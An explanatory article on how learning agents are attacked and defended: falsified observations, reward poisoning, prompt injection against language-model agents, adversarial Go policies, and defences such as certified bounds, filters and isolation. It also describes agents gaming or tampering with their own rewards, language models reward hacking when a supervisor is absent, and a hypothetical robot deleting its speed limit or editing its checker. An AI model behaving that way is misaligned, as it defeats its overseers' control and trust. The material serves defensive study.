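# Adversarial attacks and self-modification in learning agents, and the defences of verification and isolation

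## What a learning agent consists of and which parts can be attacked

A learning agent is a system that acts, receives observations and feedback, and changes its behaviour as a result. Examples include a program that learns a video game by trial and error, and an assistant that runs on a large language model, reads files and web pages, calls other software and keeps notes between tasks. Such an agent can stop serving its purpose in two ways. An outsider can corrupt what it perceives or the feedback it learns from, or the agent can change its own reward, code or objective without an attacker. Computer security developed around the first danger and AI safety research around the second, but both affect the same few parts of the agent and call for much the same defences.

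### The loop of observation, action and reward

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building is an example of a learning agent. It has a camera, a counter that goes up by one whenever a parcel leaves its tray at a door, and write access to its own program, which its makers allowed so that it could install updates overnight. The camera supplies an image, the program chooses a movement, and the robot moves. If the counter rises, the learning part of the program makes the movements that came before the rise more likely next time. Then the loop repeats.

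Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such trial-and-error learners, describes the loop as a Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard form: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a starting state. At each step the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The reward function returns the number R(s, a), and T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards. In most of the paper's test worlds, which are grids of at most ten cells by ten, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts one, so an agent that arrives on its twelfth step collects 38.

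A Markov decision process simplifies the robot's situation in two ways. It assumes that the agent observes the state itself, but the robot has only an image of the door, which somebody can change without changing the door. It also keeps the agent's program outside S, where no action can affect it. The robot's program is a file on a disk the robot can write to, so the program is part of the world that the robot's actions can change.

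An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. For the robot, this might be a neural network that turns recent images into wheel commands, and the network need not contain any statement of the robot's purpose. Other agents plan by predicting several possible courses of events, scoring each with a utility function, and taking the action with the best expected score. The function might give one point for every parcel at the right door by five o'clock and minus ten for every collision. Unlike reward, which reaches an agent from outside after it has acted, a utility function is part of the agent and is applied before it acts. Whether a planner would choose to alter its own utility function depends on how it scores its future, and theorists distinguish three kinds of self-modifying agent by how they do this scoring.

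The reward channel is everything that produces and carries feedback, such as the switch in the delivery robot's tray and the counter or, for other agents, human raters, tests and automatic graders. Even an intact channel may measure the wrong thing. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The delivery robot could similarly pick up a parcel it has just dropped. To measure the gap between the reward and the designers' real standard, Leike and colleagues gave each test world a second scoring function, hidden from the agent, that scores the agent by that standard.

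### The same parts in a language-model agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The scaffolding also supplies the model's prompts and memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into four stores of state: the model's weights (the numbers set by training); memory and context; tools and skills; and the workflow that routes work between steps or agents.

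The robot's parts all have counterparts here, though they are less clearly separated. Observations are text, such as a user's request, a web page or a tool's output. Actions are also text, which the scaffold carries out as commands. The policy is mostly in the weights, but the same weights can produce different actions when the memory or the prompt differs. During training, reward comes from raters, tests and graders. After release, it comes from sources such as a failed test or a user's correction. These agents rarely have an explicit utility function. Their objective is partly a disposition that training left in the weights and partly an instruction in the prompt.

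The distinction between visible reward and intended result still applies when the older gridworld tests are converted to text. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the 2017 gridworlds as text and gave them to four language models. The prompt included the grid, the agent's identity and the permitted actions, but not the aim. In a world where a shortcut costs the agent points only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. In another, built as a race circuit, it stepped on and off a single reward tile instead of completing laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told one of the weaker models to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but a stronger model reached 48.42 without that instruction. Ambiguity about the aim therefore explained only part of the gap. The models were either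 small or from 2025, so these figures don't show how often current models behave this way.

One result shows that an agent can earn a high hidden score by mistake. In an environment that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, a Qwen model scored near the maximum because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked onto it.

### What can change, and at whose hand

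In an observation attack, an outsider changes what the agent perceives without changing the state of the world. In reward poisoning, an outsider changes the feedback the agent learns from. In reward tampering, the agent itself interferes with its reward channel. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes this from gaming. The robot games its counter if it delivers one parcel twice, but tampers with the counter if it writes in a larger number. Self-modification occurs when an agent's own actions change its code, weights, scaffold or objective. Ordinary learning does not count, because the designers' training procedure makes the change, but the robot editing the file that contains that procedure does.

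Some of the attacks open to an outsider are already possible on commercial robots. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that a researcher had found a way to change the orders and destinations of restaurant delivery robots made by Pudu Robotics. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that could let an intruder take over whole fleets. The table lists these with a gridworld task and some invented cases for the delivery robot.

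| Target | Change by an outsider | Change by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A sticker on a door sign makes the camera image show the wrong room number | In the Tomato Watering gridworld, the agent steps onto a tile from which every tomato looks watered |
| Reward | Somebody sends the counter false delivery signals for parcels left in the stairwell | The robot writes a larger number into its own counter |
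| Code | An intruder takes over a fleet of Unitree robots | The robot deletes the speed limit from its program, because slow trips keep the count down |
| Objective | An intruder gives Pudu's robots new destinations | The robot replaces "bring parcels to the right door" with "keep the counter high" |

Surveys of attacks on reinforcement learners often classify them slightly differently. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) groups attacks by whether they target the state, action, model or reward. The table needs no separate row for actions because an outsider who replaces the robot's wheel commands has in effect replaced its policy.

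The rows overlap in language-model agents because instructions and observations arrive in the same form. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a body that catalogues software weaknesses, puts "goal hijack" first and gives the EchoLeak incident as the example, in which hidden text made an office assistant leak data. In this attack, known as prompt injection, the outsider altered only something the assistant read, and this changed the assistant's objective. The list also includes poisoned memory and ends with "rogue agents" that conceal things and act on their own without any attacker.

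An outside attacker and the agent itself can exploit the same weakness in a reward model. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded according to a count of parcels that a small neural network judges, from photographs, to be at the right door. An outsider might search for a photograph that fools the network. The robot, in searching for ways to raise the count, may also find an angle from which the network accepts a parcel left in the stairwell. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this point about learned reward models in general, with the qualification that the agent cannot feed the model any input it likes and has to bring about the deceptive scene in its environment. A defence against hostile inputs to the reward model is therefore worth having even where there is no outside attacker.

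### The core, and why a learner is hard to vouch for

Some parts of a learning agent need more protection than others. A safety case is the argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and the core consists of the parts whose integrity that argument depends on. The core usually includes the objective, the grader, the rules and the monitor, but the exact parts depend on the argument for the given system. If a robot is safe because a separate motor controller prevents it from moving faster than walking pace, the controller is core, and a faulty policy can't make the robot exceed that speed.

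Engineers can sometimes prove once that a fixed program is correct. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Russell and colleagues give the form of such a proof for an agent as "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". But designers tend to use learning when they do not know enough about the environment to write φ down. Statistical learning theory offers a weaker assurance, that the error is probably small. In 2015, bounds on the error mostly covered independent samples or simple agents that observe everything, and even in those cases a useful guarantee required impractical amounts of data.

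A robot that keeps learning after a safety check on Monday will have a different policy by Friday, and the check is evidence only about the earlier one. In language-model agents, such changes can be hard to spot because they don't require any harmful text to enter the system. Chen and colleagues follow a single sentence saying that a certain user wants the fastest option even at a higher price. On a web page, the sentence is an unverified claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, and in a workflow rule it can steer many later tasks, including purchases. It gains authority at each step, although nobody rewrites it. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety checks belong at the transition from one version of the agent to the next, and again when the agent reuses what it stored. That seems right, but it requires many more checks, and an agent that can edit its own program may also be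 able to edit the checker.

### Gates and the four defences

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change to an agent. Suppose the robot's gate has to enforce the property "never faster than walking pace near people". The gate is sound if it never accepts a change that violates the property, and complete if it never rejects a change that satisfies it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that accepts a change after a hundred test drives without a violation is useful but not sound, because the robot may still violate the property on a later drive.

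A sound check guarantees only the stated property. If that property is that the counter rises only when a parcel leaves the tray at a door, a robot that delivers the same parcel all afternoon will pass. Success at the task is not a substitute for a check either. Chen and colleagues describe an agent's update process with one term for how useful a candidate change looks and another for whether the agent has authority to adopt it. A change can look very useful without the agent having that authority.

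Four defences protect the agent at different moments:

- Static analysis establishes properties of a program or network by examining it without running it, and so acts before the agent starts or before an update takes effect.
- Run-time verification checks the running system's actual sequence of events against a formal specification, by means of a monitor that may block, replace or report an action as it happens.
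- Reflective analysis is a system's examination of its own code, state or reasoning, and acts when the system is about to accept a change or has a fault to repair.
- Isolation is an arrangement in which neither the agent nor an outsider can alter the core, and it has to hold for as long as the agent runs.

### How two fields came to share the problem

In their 2015 research priorities, Russell and colleagues divided work on robust AI into four areas: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that those requirements are the right ones), security against manipulation by unauthorised parties, and human control. In the near term, security meant protection against intruders and exploitable bugs. In the longer term, they expected very capable reinforcement learners to try to manipulate their reward signals, and they proposed research on "containers"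 for systems whose behaviour nobody could yet trust. They suggested that defending against attacks from within a system as well as from outside would raise new questions for computer security. They also expected systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times, to be especially difficult to verify.

Other work soon borrowed particular tools from computer security. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested using a sandbox, a standard device for confining untrusted programs, to keep an agent away from its own reward signal, but warned that such engineering would not catch every bug. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (January 2017), a map of the field that the Future of Life Institute produced for a conference, covered extra protection for the utility function, containment, hostile inputs to machine learning and tripwires in a single chapter on security. A tripwire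 is a deliberately planted weakness with an alarm that goes off when an intruder, or an agent gaming its reward, exploits it. Other chapters covered safer self-modification, static analysis and the verification of learners whose behaviour changes with new data, mostly as problems that few people had worked on. By the end of that year, Leike and colleagues had a single suite of test environments that covered both self-modification and adversaries.

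Governments later took up the combined view. In its 2026 notice on agent security, NIST asks about hostile data, backdoors planted in models, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

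## Attacks through what the agent perceives

A sticker that makes a delivery robot's camera show the wrong room number is a simple observation attack. The parcel still belongs in the same room, but the robot drives past it.

### The definition and its neighbours

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises observation attacks by adding an adversary to the Markov decision process. At each step, when the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent a substitute ŝ from a permitted set B(s). For example, if an attacker can shift a robot's location signal by up to half a metre, B(s) is the set of all positions within half a metre of the true one. The agent follows its policy π as if ŝ were the true state, taking action a with probability π(a | ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on s.

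An agent's robustness is always relative to a particular B(s). An attacker without limits could show the agent the same picture forever, and then no policy could do better than one that ignores its sensors. In experiments, B(s) usually contains every observation in which no number differs from its true value by more than a budget ε. For Atari video games, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel brightness to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image. Under attack, an agent that had scored the maximum of 21 at Pong scored the minimum of −21.

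Distribution shift, in which an agent meets conditions that its training did not cover, can cause similar failures. For example, a robot trained in a simulator may then work in a building with dimmer corridors. Because nobody chose these conditions to exploit the robot's policy, they are rarely the worst possible. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also distinguish false observations from altered dynamics, in which the state itself changes. A faulty sensor that wrongly detects a puddle produces a false observation, while a real puddle alters the dynamics by making the wheels slip.

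*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the damage from three kinds of attack in a small experiment. An agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid in 20 steps, earns a point for each step at the goal and loses 20 for each entry into a lava cell. Without an attack, it scored 3. An attacker that could act only in two regions near the corners cut the score to 0 by moving the agent, to −100 by falsifying the position the agent perceived, and to −160 by replacing its moves. After being moved, an agent can still see where it is and walk away from the lava, but an agent that perceives a false position may walk into it.

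### How small changes add up

Suppose the robot decides between turning left and turning right by adding up three sensor readings with the weights 2, −1 and 3. A positive total means left, and the total is now 0.5. An attacker who can change each reading by up to ε = 0.1 lowers the first, raises the second and lowers the third. The total changes by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.6 and ends at −0.1, so the robot turns right. The largest shift an attacker can cause is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Any ε above 0.5/6, or about 0.083, is enough to flip this choice.

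That sum grows with the number of inputs, and an Atari observation has more than 6,000. If each input had a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every input by 1/255 in the worst direction would shift the sum by about 2.4. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about 0.03. An agent can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an adversary whose changes are no larger than the noise.

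The difference is just as clear in trained networks, which are not linear. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a simulated four-legged walker earned 5,687 points without interference and 5,261 under random noise. Under the strongest attack, it earned −872 because it walked in the wrong direction.

Agents that don't use neural networks are also vulnerable. The same 2021 paper includes a gridworld agent that looks up its moves in a table and so makes no approximation errors. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell still repeatedly sent it into a trap. The agent's policy was optimal with accurate sensors but was not designed to handle false readings.

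### The attacker's decision problem

An attacker can do more harm by leaving some of the agent's decisions unchanged than by altering them all. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid in which the routes to the reward and to the worst outcome pass through the same cell and leave it by the same move. An attack that changes every decision pushes the agent off the harmful route at that cell. The best attacker leaves that move unchanged and intervenes later, so it has to plan ahead.

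Planning ahead is what a Markov decision process describes, and the attacker faces one of its own. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is simply part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's states are the states of the world, its available actions in s are the substitutes in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Let V(s) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s under the worst attack, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ just below 1. Then

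V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The attacker tries each permitted substitute, works out which actions the agent would take on seeing it, and adds the immediate reward to the value of the states that follow. The substitute with the lowest total is the best attack in that state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that applying this equation repeatedly converges on the right values.

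Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore find strong attacks. The attacker needs no access to the agent's weights. It can run the agent, observe the results and treat each loss to the agent as a gain, which is how the 2021 paper produced the backward-walking robot. McMahan and colleagues extended the result to an attacker who can also alter states, actions and rewards. They split each time step into four moments, one for each kind of interference, and showed that the attacker's problem is still a Markov decision process, only moderately larger than the original. If the rewards take finitely many values, a computer can solve the attacker's problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

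### Why the defender's problem is harder

The designers fix a policy before release, and the attacker studies it afterwards. The best defence is therefore the policy that performs best against the worst attack on it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. McMahan and colleagues showed that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so there is probably no efficient method for the general case. If the agent sees the true state and the task has a fixed length, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. When observations can be falsified, the attacker has the advantage of knowing the true state, while the agent has to infer it from reports that may be false.

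In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, the agent earns a point by moving on from state 1 or by staying in state 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy collects a discounted total of 100. If the adversary shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3, the agent makes the wrong choice every time and collects 0. An agent that tosses a coin collects 50 with or without the attack, because its behaviour does not depend on what it sees. An agent that always stays collects 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3 but nothing if it starts in state 1. Under attack, no policy that uses only the current observation is best from all three starting states.

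Memory helps because an agent can detect a false observation by comparing it with earlier ones. If the robot was in room 12 a second ago, it cannot now be in room 40. In the gridworld with one-cell shifts, a policy with eight internal memory states recovered nearly all the lost reward against a known adversary. Knowing where an attacker can act also helps. McMahan and colleagues' defending agent knew which parts of the lava grid were unguarded, walked between them and still scored 3. Designers of real systems seldom have this knowledge, and exact methods for problems with hidden states work only on small problems.

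### What adversarial training and certified bounds provide

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, but in its crudest form it can reduce performance more than the attacks do. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, an ordinary agent controlling a simulated one-legged hopper scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. After training with attacks on half the steps, the agent scored 174 without an attack.

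Their own method instead penalises the policy for changing its action probabilities when the observation moves within B(s). They proved that the loss from the worst attack is at most a constant α times the largest such change, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. This bound justifies the penalty but gives little assurance in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while an attack can reduce the agent's return by at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no attack can shift the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

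In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and a learned adversary in alternation and gave the agent a memory. The scores for a simulated two-legged runner show the gain and the price:

| Training | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 |
| Penalty for unstable actions | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Alternating adversary, memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

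The penalty alone lowered the normal score by about half, and the combined method lowered it by about 13%. In the 2020 tests, however, the penalty raised the normal score of a simulated humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624. The last column shows the worst result from hundreds of attackers, which is strong evidence but not a guarantee, because a better attacker could lower the score further.

A certified bound proves, only for a given observation, that no substitute in B(s) changes the agent's action. The linear robot has a margin of 0.5, and the largest shift at a budget of 0.05 is 0.3, so it is certain to turn left. For a neural network, the usual methods compute an upper limit on the shift that may exceed the true maximum, so the check is sound but can fail to certify an action that no substitute would change. At a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues could certify every action in Pong and Freeway,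 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. A second Pong agent, trained differently, kept its perfect score under attack although they could certify none of its actions.

A guarantee about actions rarely guarantees the total reward. It does in Pong, where no attack within the budget can change any action in the recorded games. In RoadRunner, a single uncertified frame may lead to a different action, and from there to states that nobody checked. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified reward out of reach for most tasks. Obtaining the certificates also lowered the Freeway agent's normal score from 34 to 30. The certificates cover only the stated budget, so a certificate for changes of 1/255 does not apply to a sticker on a door sign, which changes a few pixels by a great deal. A certificate also does not establish that the original action was right.

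### Opponents that make only legal moves

Some attackers do not alter the agent's inputs. In Go, both players see the whole board and can influence each other only by placing a stone or passing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against a version that plays far better than any human. In the formal definition, B(s) contains only s here, so even a perfect certificate against false observations would not have stopped the attack. The attacker's problem still has the same form as before, because KataGo's policy is fixed and is therefore part of an environment that the adversary can learn to exploit.

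The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. This training used 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule to prevent the early passes and repeated the procedure. The new adversary let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness and has no general skill at the game.

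Go should be a good place to repair such a weakness, because the program is far stronger than people, the attacker has few options, and a beginner can learn to avoid the trap in minutes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding hand-written examples of the ring positions to its training. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to beat them. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The last column of the table gives the number of positions the defending program examined per move; KataGo needs about 64 to play above human level.

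| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| Hand-written positions | New attack without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-written positions | Attack with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary from the rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
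| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

All three defences made attacks harder but failed against new adversaries. The program that went through nine rounds beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo examined 4,096 positions. However, training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, and training the last adversary from the rounds took 26%. Almost all the successful attacks used variants of the same ring. The variants look alike to a human, but training KataGo on one did not reliably protect it against the next. The transformer was also vulnerable, so convolution cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

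In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a faster way to produce them. A different network design may also help. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolution with a transformer and greatly reduced the ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44%, but Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable.

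Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other games in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. They used language models to write an attacker's reward function for tasks such as a simulated sumo match. Their attackers could see the victim's observations but not its network, and they outperformed attackers trained with earlier methods that rewarded only winning.

### Prompt injection

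Prompt injection, the kind of attack behind the EchoLeak incident, is the most important observation attack on language-model agents. It leaves the facts behind the user's request unchanged. For example, an invoice is still for the same amount and due to the same supplier, but the accompanying email now contains an instruction to pay somebody else.

Certified bounds for small perturbations do not help against attacks through text. Words have no equivalent of a 1/255 change in pixel value, and an attacker who controls a web page can write as much as it will hold. Certifying against larger changes would not solve the problem, because a certificate guarantees that the agent's action stays the same for every permitted input, and an assistant that reads email should act differently when the email is different. If a colleague moves a meeting from three o'clock to four, that one-word change should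 change the calendar. The agent should be able to use text from outsiders as information without following it as instructions, and no measure of distance between two texts captures that property. Defences that separate instructions from untrusted data address it more directly, and they are a form of isolation.

Without a certificate, the evidence is measured attack success rates, which depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, held a public competition against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with nearly 2,000 participants, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 led to a policy violation such as unauthorised access to data.

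That is a little over 3% of attempts, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the best ones succeeded much more often than average. The organisers built a benchmark from the most effective attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

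A later competition also required attacks to go unnoticed by the user, since a user who sees nothing unusual has no reason to stop the agent. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The accompanying paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), covers agents that use tools, write code and operate a computer.

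Added defences block many attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send a forbidden message. The organisers counted how often the assistant made the call to send it, and how often it did so without triggering a detector. The second count was clearly lower, so the detectors helped even against people who kept revising their attacks.

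Defences look stronger when they are tested against a fixed list of attacks than when the attacks adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce forbidden content). Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks. It tested an undefended model and seven defences, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model. The paper attributes part of the weakness to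 adversarial training on too narrow a range of strategies, which is also why KataGo's defences failed.

Newer models remain vulnerable to persistent attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), language models attacked other language models and revised their attempts after each failure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. When the attacker could query it 150 times, 13% of attacks on it succeeded, and at the largest budget 34% did. A robustness figure therefore means little without the attacker's budget. These figures are not comparable with the 3% from the 2025 competition, because each attack here could include many attempts.

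The most encouraging result comes from a check outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups, with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed them but took longer. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before it reached the user, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering out secrets is easier than most checks because the designers know which secrets to look for. A payment to the wrong account may look exactly like a correct one, so a program that checks payments needs a record of what the user asked for that the attacker cannot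 tamper with.

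## Corruption of the reward signal by outsiders and by the agent

Reward poisoning changes an agent's policy, so its effects can outlast the attack. A delivery robot trained on poisoned rewards can keep leaving parcels in the wrong place after the attacker has gone, until enough accurate feedback corrects it. If the attacker only falsifies the robot's location signal, the policy stays the same and the robot makes mistakes only while the false signal lasts.

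### When false rewards change what an agent learns

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with a reward of 0.4. It averages the rewards it has received from each and usually picks the action with the higher average. An attacker subtracts 0.7 whenever the agent picks the better action. The agent then receives only 0.3 for that action, so it learns to prefer the worse one, and the true reward of its usual choice falls from 1.0 to 0.4. An attacker who only lowers the better action's reward has to subtract more than 0.6, the gap between the two rewards. Subtracting 0.5 would leave the better action at 0.5, and the agent would still prefer it.

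Smaller changes are enough if the attacker also raises the reward for the worse action. If the true rewards are 1 and 0.4, subtracting 0.31 from the first and adding 0.31 to the second makes them look like 0.69 and 0.71. If every change is smaller than 0.3, the order cannot reverse.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning to agents whose actions affect what happens later. At each step the attacker chooses an amount δ between −Δ and Δ, and the agent receives r + δ instead of the true reward r. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each estimate is the discounted total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

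A change of Δ at every step adds up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on, which comes to Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang, Ma and colleagues proved that in the long run no attack can push an estimate further than this from its correct value, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and takes gradually smaller learning steps. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can lower one estimate and raise the other by at most this amount. The attack must therefore fail if

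Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2,

where g is the smallest gap in any state between the value of the best action and that of the next best. They also constructed an attack that eventually forces the attacker's chosen policy on the agent whenever

Δ > (1 + γ) G / 2,

where G is the largest gap that the attacker needs to reverse.

In the two-action example, one choice doesn't affect the next, so γ is 0 and both limits are 0.3. With γ = 0.9 and equal gaps, the second limit is 19 times the first. One of the paper's test worlds is a corridor of five cells with a goal at the right end, where the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end. Attacks there must fail if Δ is below 0.0069 and can succeed if it is above 0.132. The theory doesn't cover the range between these limits, but attacks with Δ = 0.1 worked in the experiments.

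The first limit suggests designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value. This defence helps only if something restricts the size of the attacker's changes. An attacker who can replace a five-star rating with one star can change a reward by the full width of the scale, so no choice of rewards on that scale guarantees that the attack will fail.

### Why the attack becomes cheaper

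In the two-action example, the attacker changes the reward only when the agent picks the better action, which a successful attack makes rare. Suppose that the rewards have no random noise and that the agent chooses at random for its first ten steps, then with probability 10/t at step t. Half of its random choices fall on the better action. On average, the attacker has to intervene about 28 times in the first thousand steps and about 62 times in the first million. At 0.7 per intervention, the total change to the rewards is about 19 after a thousand steps and about 44 after a million. An attacker who instead added 0.7 to the worse action's reward would have to intervene at almost every step, for a total change of nearly 700,000 over a million steps.

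In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied two widely used methods of learning from repeated choices. They proved that the total amount an attacker must subtract from the rewards to promote one action grows only as log T over T steps. The attacker does not need to know the actions' true values. After the learner chooses any other action, the attacker uses the rewards so far to calculate the smallest subtraction that keeps that action's average safely below the promoted action's average. Jun and colleagues had in mind commercial systems, such as news sites that learn which articles attract clicks. There, one program picks the article and the click reaches the learning program later by another route, so an intruder may be able to alter the record on the way.

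*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) introduced an attack on UCB, one of the two methods, in which the total change to the rewards grows more slowly. The part that depends on the number of steps, T, grows as the square root of log T, so it rises by about 41% between a thousand and a million steps. The paper also proved a lower limit on the total change needed, which shows that attackers cannot do much better.

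Attackers can also save time by adapting to what the agent has learned. A non-adaptive attacker in the corridor changes the reward by an amount that depends only on the agent's position and action. The attacker then has to wait for the agent's random exploration to cover every cell, which can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cells. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's table of estimates, uses false rewards to lead the agent to the cell that matters, and then changes the estimates there. Zhang, Ma and colleagues proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially if the attacker wants to control a few states and can make large enough changes to the reward.

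They counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent had not yet adopted the attacker's policy. The count was 9,430 for a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 and 30.4 for an adaptive one with Δ = 1. Their best attack, improved with reinforcement learning, reduced it to 13. Some of that difference comes from the larger Δ, since at Δ = 0.1 the adaptive attacks were no better than the others. But when both kinds had the same large Δ, the count grew exponentially with the length of the corridor for non-adaptive attacks and only linearly for adaptive ones. These results assume an attacker who knows the environment and can see the agent's table, which few outsiders can.

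A much cruder attack can also work. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) tested an attacker that knew nothing about the agent and reversed the sign of some of the rewards the agent received on reaching a goal in a 20-by-20 grid. When the attacker reversed 30% of these rewards, some agents that explored little partly recovered. Above 40%, every agent lost its learned policy.

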